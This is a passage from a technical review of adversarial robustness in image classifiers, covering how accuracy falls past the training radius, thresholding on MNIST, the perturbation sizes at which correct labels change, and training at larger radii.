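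This conclusion depends on what current training can achieve at the larger radii. If a new method reached 60% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the 17.6% would start to look like a failure to extend beyond training, much as the 15% on MNIST does. The 32% figure is especially uncertain. Shaeiri and colleagues did not tune that network, which might have raised the score, and they did not run their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, which might have lowered it. MadryLab did no tuning either, and expects that tuning would add a few percentage points to the accuracies in its grids.

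Training at a larger radius can also raise accuracy at a smaller one. At an ℓ2 test radius of 0.25, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 0.5 scores 82.3%, slightly above the 81.2% of the network trained at 0.25. At a test radius of 0.1, Durgule's network trained at 0.2 scores 75.3%, compared with 73.0% for the one trained at 0.1. Training at the larger radius lowers accuracy on clean images, by 1.6 points for Durgule's pair, 2 points for the CIFAR-10 pair, and 14.5 points on ImageNet between training radii of 4/255 and 8/255.

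### Stronger and more recent models

Apart from Durgule's small network, all of these networks date from 2017 to 2020, and their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is far below that of today's best models. None of them is a vision-language model, which would handle both pictures and text. Stronger models may not show the same even decline.

Scionis and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the full robustness curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness. Curves of stronger models would also be a better test of the cliff, because these models start further from the floor. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% at 8/255. If it kept losing accuracy at the same pace, it would have about 57% at 16/255, a retained fraction of 76%. If it instead retained a third, like the ResNet-50 from 2019, it would have about 25% and a slope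 ratio of 2.7. That would be a marked acceleration, whereas the ResNet-50 had a slope ratio of only 1.1 with the same retained fraction. One more test at 16/255 would distinguish the two cases, and a few more between 8/255 and 16/255 would show whether any drop was sudden.

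## Why training at one radius need not protect beyond it

On MNIST, accuracy collapsed just past the training radius, while on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it kept falling at about the same rate as inside the radius. Part of the explanation is that the training objective places no requirement on the network beyond the radius. The rest seems to depend on the images, particularly how close their pixels are to pure black or white and how many test images already fail inside the radius.

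### The objective stops at the radius

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs for training images changed by ε or less. Two networks that give identical outputs for all those images therefore have the same loss, even if one fails at 1.01ε and the other stays correct up to 3ε.

In a simple example, each input is a single number, with one training example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 6, and the training radius is 1. The classifier answers A below some boundary and B above it. An attacker can move the A example as far as 1 and the B example as far as 5, so any boundary between 1 and 5, including 1.01 and 3, gives a worst-case error of zero. At a test radius of 1.1, an attacker can make the classifier with its boundary at 1.01 get the A example wrong, while the classifier with its boundary at 3 gets both examples right until the radius reaches 3.

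In practice, networks train on cross-entropy loss instead of counting errors. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it keeps falling as that probability rises. Suppose the classifier computes the score $k(b-x)$, where $b$ is the boundary and $k$ is the steepness, and converts the score to a probability with the logistic function. If $m$ is the score in favour of the correct label, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Under the strongest attack at radius 1, $m$ is $k(b-1)$ for the A example and $k(5-b)$ for the B example.

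| Boundary | Steepness | Worst-case error | Average cross-entropy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 1.01 | 200 | 0 | 0.063 |

At equal steepness, the loss is lower with the boundary at 3 than at 1.01, so cross-entropy favours some extra distance, but the benefit shrinks quickly. The loss on the A example drops by 0.56 when the boundary moves from 1.01 to 3, and by only 0.11 when it moves from 3 to 5. Training can also lower the loss by making the classifier steeper. In the last row, the boundary is still at 1.01, yet the loss is half that of the gentler classifier with its boundary at 3.

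The optimiser also affects where the boundary ends up. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) analyses data that a classifier can separate without error. On such data, adversarial training combined with gradient-based methods strongly favours boundaries far from the data and reaches them quickly, whereas either method alone may need exponentially many steps. The paper leaves non-separable data for future work, so its result may not carry over to deep networks trained on photographs.

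Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, analyzed how a single step of adversarial training changes an image's fooling distance. Their main theorem uses a loss equal to the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. This loss is negative while the classifier is right and zero at the boundary. Suppose the training radius is 8, an image has a fooling distance of 12, and the worst loss within the radius is −2. If a training step lowers that worst loss to −3, an attacker must now go further than 8 to reach a loss of −2. Reaching zero takes at least as large a change as reaching −2, so the step has raised a lower bound on the fooling distance, but the distance itself could still have shrunk from 12 to 9.

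If an image's fooling distance is smaller than the training radius, the same step raises only an upper bound on that distance, so the distance itself may not grow. Ding and colleagues argue that the lower-bound result also holds approximately for cross-entropy. So adversarial training pushes boundaries past the radius only indirectly, and only for images that already withstand the attack.

In real networks, examples are often farther from the decision boundary than robustness requires. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) describes this excess distance along adversarial directions in adversarially trained networks, and reports that more examples have it as ε increases. The CIFAR-10 network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, which kept 62% accuracy at twice that radius, fits this description. The objective allows accuracy to collapse past the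 radius, but something else must determine whether it does.

### A pile-up of fooling distances

If training left many images with decision boundaries just past the training radius, the robustness curve would bend there. Risse and colleagues looked at curves for networks trained at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 4/255 on German traffic signs, and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST change slope at about the training radius, but the paper reports no such change for the other two datasets.

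Risse and colleagues write only that the bend "could be a sign of overfitting" to the chosen radius, and that a training procedure might achieve a low error by moving boundaries until they are just over that radius away from the images. Their caution is appropriate because the training combined adversarial training with maximum margin regularisation, an extra term that pushes boundaries away from the training images. This term could have caused the bend or contributed to it.

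The MNIST curve for this network bends near 0.1, whereas the network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 0.3 did not collapse until after 0.3. If the digits themselves determined where the drop occurs, both networks should have dropped at the same radius. The two networks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the drop moves with the training radius.

The measured accuracies are strong evidence of a pile-up on MNIST, while the ℓ2 results for CIFAR-10 are evidence against one. Even on MNIST, a pile-up only describes the sudden drop in another way and does not explain what causes it.

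### Black and white pixels on MNIST

The best-understood cause is specific to images that are nearly black and white. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that in an average MNIST image, more than 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of 0.3 therefore leaves nearly every pixel closer to its original extreme than to the opposite one.

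Mądry and colleagues found that their adversarially trained MNIST networks had learned to use this. The first layer has 32 filters, each of which normally computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image. The two adversarially trained networks they inspected used only three of these filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter just multiplies each pixel by a constant α. The network then subtracts a constant β and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU, so the output is

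$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)=\max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta)$$

With α = 1, the filter outputs zero for any pixel at or below the threshold β. An attack of size ε cannot lift a pixel that starts below β − ε over this threshold, so the output stays zero. (For other values of α, the threshold is β/α.) Mądry and colleagues' networks learned this behavior entirely through adversarial training.

The protection ends once the attack is large enough to cross the threshold. Take a filter with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and an attacker who raises black pixels and lowers white ones as far as possible:

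| Test radius | Black pixel becomes | Filter output | White pixel becomes | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Up to radius 0.3, black pixels produce no output. At 0.4, the attacker can make any black pixel produce a signal, which the later layers never received from black pixels during training. Nearly all background pixels start at the same value, so they cross the threshold at the same radius in every image. This would explain why so many digits fail within such a narrow range of radii. It also fits the result of Galloway and colleagues, who degraded one of these networks by brightening the whole image by more than 0.3.

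The threshold could have been higher. Any value between 0.3 and 0.7 separates black from white pixels under an attack of size 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would keep doing so until the radius reached 0.5. But training at 0.3 does little to favor 0.5 over 0.31, much as it did little to push the one-dimensional classifier's boundary. The sudden drop on MNIST therefore probably comes from the combination of an objective that stops at 0.3 and pixels that all reach the threshold at once. The network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained further at 0.4 withstood attacks of that size, which is consistent with its threshold having moved up.

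In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a mathematical model of such images in which this kind of drop can be derived exactly. Every pixel is +1 or −1, and each class has a template that its pixels match slightly more often than not. The classifier first replaces each pixel with +1 or −1 according to its sign, which undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, if the pixels carry enough information about the class, such a classifier trained on a single example is very likely to have an error of at most 1% at every radius below 1. Above 1, the attacker can choose the sign of every pixel, and accuracy falls to zero. A radius of 1 in this model corresponds to 0.5 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1.

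### Testing the thresholding explanation

If thresholding accounts for most of the robustness on MNIST, adding it by hand should make an ordinary network robust. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network with no adversarial training. At a radius of up to 0.3, an attack can flip at most about 47 of the 784 rounded pixels (6%). The network's error under a multi-step gradient attack was at most 11.4%, close to the 10.7% that Mądry and colleagues measured for their adversarially trained network under their strongest attack.

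Rounding has no useful gradient, which alone can make a gradient attack less effective, so the true error may be higher than 11.4%. The 6% limit still holds for any attack. Tramèr and colleagues also found that both networks had only 65% accuracy when the digits were rotated by 20 degrees and attacked. When five random pixels in each image were also flipped, both fell below 50%. The similarity suggests that the adversarially trained network works much like the rounded one.

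Other attempts to build thresholding in by hand had mixed results. Mądry and colleagues copied the learned features, including the thresholding filters, into networks without adversarial training, and PGD fooled these networks on every test image. But Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with fixed thresholding filters, used ordinary training, and reached nearly the best known robustness at a radius of 0.1. The smaller radius may explain part of the difference. ReLU filters also remove less of the attack than rounding does. In the table above, an attack of 0.3 still lowers the output for a white pixel from 0.7 to 0.4, whereas rounding restores the pixel to 1. The later layers have to tolerate the rest of the attack, and adversarial training may teach them to do so.

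In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images towards 0 or 1, which increases contrast but leaves the objects recognisable. They then trained and tested new networks on the altered images. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Blurring the edges of MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy.

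Images with more extreme pixel values also lie further apart, which could make them easier to defend for a reason unrelated to thresholding. To check this, the researchers reduced the contrast of other versions of MNIST until the average distance between classes matched that of the blurred digits. At one such distance, the attack left 91.3% of predictions unchanged on blurred digits, 94.6% on ordinary digits and 98.6% on digits with only two pixel values. Distance between classes therefore does not fully explain the differences in robustness, and the two-valued images were the most robust, as expected from thresholding. The differences remained when the researchers let the attack push pixels outside the valid range, which rules out the explanation that extreme pixels simply leave the attacker less room.

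These experiments measure robustness at the training radius, so they support the account of how MNIST networks become robust more directly than the account of how they fail. Testing the high-contrast CIFAR-10 networks past 8/255 would help with the second account. Thresholds anywhere from just above 8/255 to near the middle of the pixel range could protect those images, so the radius at which accuracy dropped would indicate how far past 8/255 the network had placed its thresholds.

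Fashion-MNIST results are hard to explain by thresholding alone. The clothes contain many shades of grey, and Ding, Lui and colleagues found that the dataset behaves more like CIFAR-10 than like MNIST. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2%, and robust accuracy was only 65.3%. When they reduced the pictures to black-and-white outlines, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 88.3% to 87.2%, and robust accuracy was 86.6%. Yet Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network lost nearly all its accuracy between 0.1 and 0.2. A collapse evidently does not require images that are almost entirely black and white, though thresholding may still contribute because the pictures have black backgrounds.

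### Why natural images behave differently

Photographs contain pixels of every brightness, so no single threshold can remove the attack from most of the image. Schmidt and colleagues added thresholding filters to a CIFAR-10 network and saw no significant difference.

MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 also misclassifies nearly half of the test images by the time the attack reaches that radius, and the fooling distances are spread across both sides of it. If training places decision boundaries slightly past the radius for some images, the spread among the others could hide the effect.

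Schmidt and colleagues offer a reason for the early failures. In their second mathematical model, each class is a cloud of points with Gaussian noise around a centre. One training example is enough for high ordinary accuracy. For high accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of fixed size, the number of examples must grow roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values, whatever the learning algorithm. Thresholding removes the need for these extra examples in the black-and-white model, but not in the Gaussian one. A classifier may therefore have enough data to recognise ordinary photographs but too little to recognise them under attack.

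The Gaussian model also gives a smooth robustness curve, at least for a linear classifier. The distance from a point to a linear boundary is proportional to a weighted sum of its coordinates, and in this model that sum follows a bell curve within each class. The fooling distances of correctly classified points follow the same bell curve, cut off at zero, so accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows. Deep networks are not linear, but the contrast with the vertical drop in the black-and-white model shows how much the shape of the curve can depend on the data.

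The idea that early failures hide a bend on natural images is still an inference, but it could be tested on images from the training set. Schmidt and colleagues report that on MNIST, robust error on test images stayed close to the error on training images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network could fully fit its training set even under attack, yet had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images must therefore have fooling distances greater than the training radius, at least as measured by PGD, while more than half of the test images do not.

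A robustness curve for those training images would stay near 100% up to the training radius, so a sharp drop beyond it would be easy to see. Such a drop would mean that many decision boundaries lie just past the radius, which the even decline on test images does not show. If the curve fell slowly instead, training would have pushed boundaries well past the radius, and the thresholding explanation for MNIST would look more like a special case.

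*MMA Training* contains the closest existing measurement. Ding, Sharma and colleagues tracked the fooling distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images while a network trained at an ℓ2 radius of 2.5. When training ended, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05, while some others had distances above 2.5. The researchers conclude that fixed-radius training enlarges the distances of easy images but not those of hard ones, which agrees with their theorem about images whose fooling distance is smaller than the radius.

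The wide spread supports the idea that fooling distances need not cluster when many images fail inside the radius. But 2.5 is two and a half times the largest ℓ2 radius MadryLab used to train its CIFAR-10 networks, and this network clearly did not fit its training set. The crucial case is a network that does fit its training set. Schmidt and colleagues trained one, but they published its accuracies and not its fooling distances.

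Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured how much a PGD attack at 8/255 changed its logits, the raw scores it computes for each class. The logits changed less on the images the network misclassified under attack than on those it still classified correctly. In networks without adversarial training, they changed more on the misclassified images. Wang and Liu conclude that the adversarially trained network's outputs are already stable on these failed images, and that the images lie too close to the decision boundary.

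The finding may partly reflect selection. When an image's top two scores are nearly equal, a small change in them is enough to flip the answer, so the fooled images would tend to include many whose scores changed little. Either way, a low fooling distance on CIFAR-10 does not mean that the attack changes the network's scores sharply, and training that only makes the scores steadier may do little to raise these images' fooling distance past the radius.

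### How dense successful perturbations are around the training radius

The training radius can affect CIFAR-10 networks in ways that robust accuracy does not measure. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure whether one perturbation of the allowed size fools the network or millions do. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) introduced a measure called adversarial sparsity to distinguish these cases.

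For ℓ2 attacks, the measurement starts with a random direction from the image. A binary search then finds the smallest angle from that direction within which the attack finds a successful perturbation whose length is exactly the test radius. The procedure averages this angle over about 100 random directions. A large average means that successful perturbations are rare. At a radius of 0.5, the average was 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees) for an ordinary 18-layer network and 0.553 radians (about 32 degrees) for one with adversarial training. For ℓ∞ attacks, the equivalent measure starts from a random perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full radius, and counts how many of those values the attacker must be able to reset for the attack to succeed.

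Olivier and Raj plotted sparsity against the test radius for a network trained at radius 0.5. Sparsity generally falls as the radius grows, but it has a local peak at 0.5, so successful perturbations are rarer at exactly the training radius than at slightly smaller or larger radii. They found a very similar pattern for ℓ∞ training at 8/255.

Robust accuracy could not peak like this, because it can never rise with the radius. Sparsity can rise because it is measured only over perturbations of exactly the given length. Olivier and Raj suggest that, for some images, adversarial training removes successful perturbations at the full training radius but leaves some smaller ones. PGD tends to produce perturbations of the maximum allowed length, so the model would mostly be trained on those.

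The peak may also be partly due to a change in which images are measured. Olivier and Raj measure sparsity only on images that the attack can fool, and there are more of these as the radius grows. Images that have only just become vulnerable probably have few successful perturbations, which would raise the average sparsity. Measuring the same images at every radius would separate this effect from a real change in sparsity around each image.

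If the peak is real, networks can be specialised to the training radius even on a dataset where accuracy shows no cliff. The specialisation is only partial, however, because sparsity was still more than five times higher for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one at radii so large that both had accuracy at or near zero.

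## How large a perturbation can be before the correct label changes

An image's label-change radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that turns it into a picture of something else. Below that radius, a classifier that switches from the correct answer has made a mistake. At or above it, an attacker can reach at least one picture for which the original label is wrong, so a classifier that never switches is also making a mistake, and some loss of accuracy against the original label is correct. Nobody can compute a photograph's label-change radius exactly, because it depends on what people see, but any perturbation that clearly changes the label gives an upper bound.

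### The grey-image bound

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because no value is more than 0.5 from the middle. The classifier gives this grey image one label, which is wrong for every original from another class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at this radius is at most 10%, so no defence can beat random guessing, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A higher measured accuracy at this radius means the attack is too weak.

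Many photographs lose their content at a smaller radius. If all of an image's pixel values lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a radius of 0.2 is enough to make it uniformly grey. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise of size 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable, whereas people can often still read an MNIST digit at 0.3.

### Distances between images of different classes

The datasets impose a second limit. Risse and colleagues searched for the closest pair of images with different labels, mostly in subsets of 10,000 images and after removing duplicates and corrupted files. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made the same measurement on training sets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances, with half of each distance in brackets.

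| Dataset | In 10,000 images | In the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 (0.44) | 0.737 (0.37) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 (0.18) | not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 (0.135, or 34/255) | 0.212 (0.106, or 27/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 (0.035, or 9/255) | not measured |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | not measured | 0.094 (0.047, or 12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | not measured | 0.180 (0.090, or 23/255) |

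If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart, no classifier can be robust on both at a radius of $d/2$ or more. Their pixel-by-pixel average is at distance $d/2$ from each, and any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. On the first set of measurements, this makes perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 impossible from a radius of about 34/255. The training set contains a closer pair, which lowers the limit to 27/255.

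Risse and colleagues put the limit for CIFAR-10 at about 0.25, the size at which an attacker can turn one image into another. Such an attacker forces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the averaging argument shows that the trade-off already begins at half that distance.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can stay correct under any perturbation smaller than half the minimum distance between classes. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier chooses the class containing the nearest image. After a change smaller than $r$, an image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays correct. The proof assumes that the classifier has access to all possible images of each class. A real network is trained on only a sample, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training can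 find such a classifier.

A few images can also change the minimum distance over millions of pairs. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels, which would make the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues reached 0.094 by removing three of the 73,257 images. A single close pair forces a classifier to get only one image wrong, so accuracy just past the limit could still be near 100%. Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network still had 68% accuracy at 0.2, slightly beyond the 0.18 in the table.

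These distances therefore can't explain why many CIFAR-10 networks misclassify a large share of the test images at a perturbation size of 8/255, which is less than a third of 27/255. If image content limits robustness at this size, the limit has to come from images outside the dataset.

### Where people begin to see something else

A dataset contains very few of the images that people can recognise. The recognisable image of a dog nearest to a given cat photograph is probably not an existing photograph, and it may be much closer to that photograph than any dog image in the dataset.

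Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this by showing people altered ImageNet photographs from nine animal categories. They used an adversarially trained network to design perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 30, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20/255. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine categories. About 90% of their answers did not match the original category. When a perturbation was designed to make people see a particular category, they chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

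The typical distance between two ImageNet images is about 130, more than four times the perturbation limit of 30. Blending a photograph towards a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect on people's answers. Moving straight towards another dataset image is evidently an inefficient way to change what a picture shows. Comparing 30 with 130 slightly overstates the gap, since 130 is a typical distance and the closest pairs must be nearer. People also had no option to answer that they couldn't tell.

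Theory also gives some support for short distances. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves that, for images with $n$ pixels on each side and for all but one class, an ℓ2 change on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ can move nearly every image out of its class. The largest possible distance between two greyscale images is $n$, so the necessary change shrinks relative to that maximum as images grow. The theorem covers every classifier, including a person. But clean photographs of cats are a tiny fraction of the pixel patterns that a person would accept as a cat, so they could all be among the exceptions.

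There is evidence that perturbations at the standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 can already change an image's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at that radius. They showed the 2,629 altered images that the network misclassified to three members of their team and to the language model GPT-4. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

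If people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. Some of their errors were not caused by the attack, because they also mislabelled some of the clean versions. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and a perturbation designed to mislead people might have changed more labels, including on the 7,371 images that the network got right. The panel was only three raters from the research team, but the result casts doubt on the usual assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the correct label.

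### Networks that keep the old answer

A network trained to withstand large perturbations may fail to respond to changes that people consider decisive, a fault called excessive invariance. The simplest case is a classifier that assigns every input the same label. On ten equal classes, its robustness curve stays at 10% at every perturbation size. Rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 causes a milder form of the fault. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person but become identical after rounding.

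The same paper contains the first human study of the problem. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, the researchers looked for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. They then moved the original towards that match by at most 0.3 per pixel. Forty people labelled the results, and the paper reports that the label changed for 21% of the images, or 14% under a stricter rule that at least 70% of the raters had to agree on the new digit. A second attack, which changed about 26 pixels by any amount, altered the label for 55% of the images, or 48% under the stricter rule.

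When the 0.3 attack changed the correct label, the networks almost never predicted the new one. But the ordinary network in that study never did either, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training was the cause.

The follow-up, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), makes a more informative comparison, testing an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on images whose correct label had changed. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label on 33% of these images and the adversarially trained one on none. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. The samples are small, about 21 and 37 images respectively. In a series of networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people also tended to fall as the training radius grew.

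Tramèr and colleagues also found this insensitivity beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on label-changing perturbations of 0.3 and above. Adversarial training at 0.2 can therefore make a network less responsive to real changes of size 0.3 without reliably protecting it from attacks of that size.

The search algorithm turned out to be a poor judge of how much a perturbation can change. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits, and people saw a new digit far more often:

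| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed by the algorithm | Label changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under perturbations of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. These are also the shares of images that people still gave the original label, so the network seems to have missed nearly every change of digit. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when people now see a different digit.

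Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this because MNIST digits are centred and upright, and crude features work well on them. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even under perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts during training, robustness at large radii became harder to achieve and the networks agreed with people more often. Those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

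Networks can be insensitive to large changes even without adversarial training. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for large perturbations that ruin a picture while keeping a CIFAR-10 network's answer correct. At an ℓ2 size of 16, the network still gave the original label every time, with nearly full confidence. Five people recognised 8% of these images, compared with 85% of the clean ones, and mostly answered that they couldn't tell. The attack worked equally well on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The study is a pilot with only 12 human judgements at the largest size, and the pictures had mostly become unreadable rather than showing a new object.

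Borji's attack succeeds if a single large perturbation doesn't change the network's answer, while robust accuracy counts an input only if no perturbation of the allowed size changes the answer. A network can therefore be insensitive in some directions even when its robustness curve is at zero, so a falling curve doesn't prove that the network's answer changes when the input's meaning does.

### The ideal robustness curve

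A curve that stays too high does prove insensitivity. Write $r(x)$ for the label-change radius of an image. A classifier that always agrees with people must change its answer once the label changes, so its robust accuracy can be no higher than

$$\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[r(x_i)>\varepsilon\right]$$

$\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images whose correct label no perturbation of size ε can change. If a network's measured accuracy $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is higher, then for at least a share $\rho(\varepsilon)-\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)$ of the images, the network still assigns the original label after a perturbation has changed the correct one.

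The hand-edited digits give a rough ceiling for $\rho^{*}$ on MNIST. The next table sets it beside the two networks of Shaeiri and colleagues:

| ℓ∞ radius | Ceiling on the ideal curve | Trained at 0.3 | Trained further at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 15% | 90% |

Using only fifty edited digits leaves an uncertainty of several points, but the gap at 0.4 is 78 points. The proven figure of 87% doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, and it is still 75 points above the ceiling. The gain from further training at 0.4 is therefore much less desirable than it looks, because training at such a large radius teaches the model to keep the old label even on pictures whose correct label has changed.

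The network trained at 0.3 has accuracy close to the ceiling at 0.4, but this doesn't mean its accuracy collapsed because the correct labels changed. In the follow-up study, the adversarially trained network, also trained at 0.3, gave the new label on only 16% of the digits that had changed at 0.4. Such networks can lose accuracy to perturbations that leave the digit readable and still keep the old label when a perturbation changes the digit. The ceiling also drops by 62 points between 0.3 and 0.4, so even a perfect classifier might not degrade gracefully on MNIST.

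On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 727 invalid images limit robust accuracy to about 93%. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, so useful robustness at that radius can still improve substantially. The limit is less certain at larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people, but none of these studies measured how many labels can change at 16/255. Some of the accuracy that networks lose between 8/255 and 16/255 may be lost because the correct label has changed, which also affects how far a robustness curve is worth plotting.

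One could instead stop counting label-changing perturbations as attacks. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines an adversarial perturbation as one that leaves the true label unchanged, so a perfect classifier would score 100% at every radius. In practice, someone has to check whether the altered images still have their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raised their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A different network or a larger radius would produce different altered images, which people would also have to check.

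## Training with larger, varied or per-example radii

If accuracy falls past the training radius, the obvious remedy is to train at a larger one. By the usual measure, this worked on MNIST, where five extra training passes at radius 0.4 extended the network's robustness from 0.3 to 0.4. But with photographs, clean accuracy falls, training can fail to make any progress, and some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Later methods try to avoid these problems by raising the radius gradually or giving each image its own radius.

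### The cost in clean accuracy

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and again at 16/255. They tried four versions of adversarial training:

- the ordinary PGD recipe,
- FAT ("friendly" adversarial training), which cuts an attack short once it has fooled the network a set number of times,
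- TRADES, which adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and the attacked image,
- AWP, which before each TRADES update also nudges the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss.

The robust accuracies below come from GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack.

| Method | Training radius | Clean | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
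| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.7% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.6% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.9% | 15.9% |

With the ordinary recipe, doubling the training radius raises accuracy by 11 points at 16/255 and lowers it by 16 points on clean images. The old and new robustness curves cross somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255. FAT also gains accuracy at large radii and loses it at small ones, but with a better trade-off. TRADES and AWP get worse at every radius in the table, including the 16/255 they trained for, so a larger training radius doesn't guarantee more robustness even at that radius.

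Tilting the curve trades robustness to small perturbations against robustness to large ones, and it requires changing only one number. Raising the curve at some radii without lowering it at others is harder, and the methods in the rest of this section are worth judging by whether they do this.

### Why training can fail to start

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) that, above some radius, a linear classifier's loss under attack is lowest when all its weights are zero. Such a classifier gives every input the same scores, so training has failed.

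Their paper sketches a case with one weight θ and one example at $x=1$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, so a negative θ classifies the example correctly. The attacker can move $x$ anywhere between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and when θ is negative, moving it to $1-\varepsilon$ maximizes the loss.

| Weight θ | Attacked loss at ε = 0.6 | Attacked loss at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.127 | 1.313 |
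| −1 | 0.513 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

At a radius of 0.6, a more negative weight keeps lowering the loss. At a radius of 1.2, the attacker can push the example past zero to −0.2, where a negative weight gives the wrong answer. A more negative weight makes that error more confident, so the best available weight is zero.

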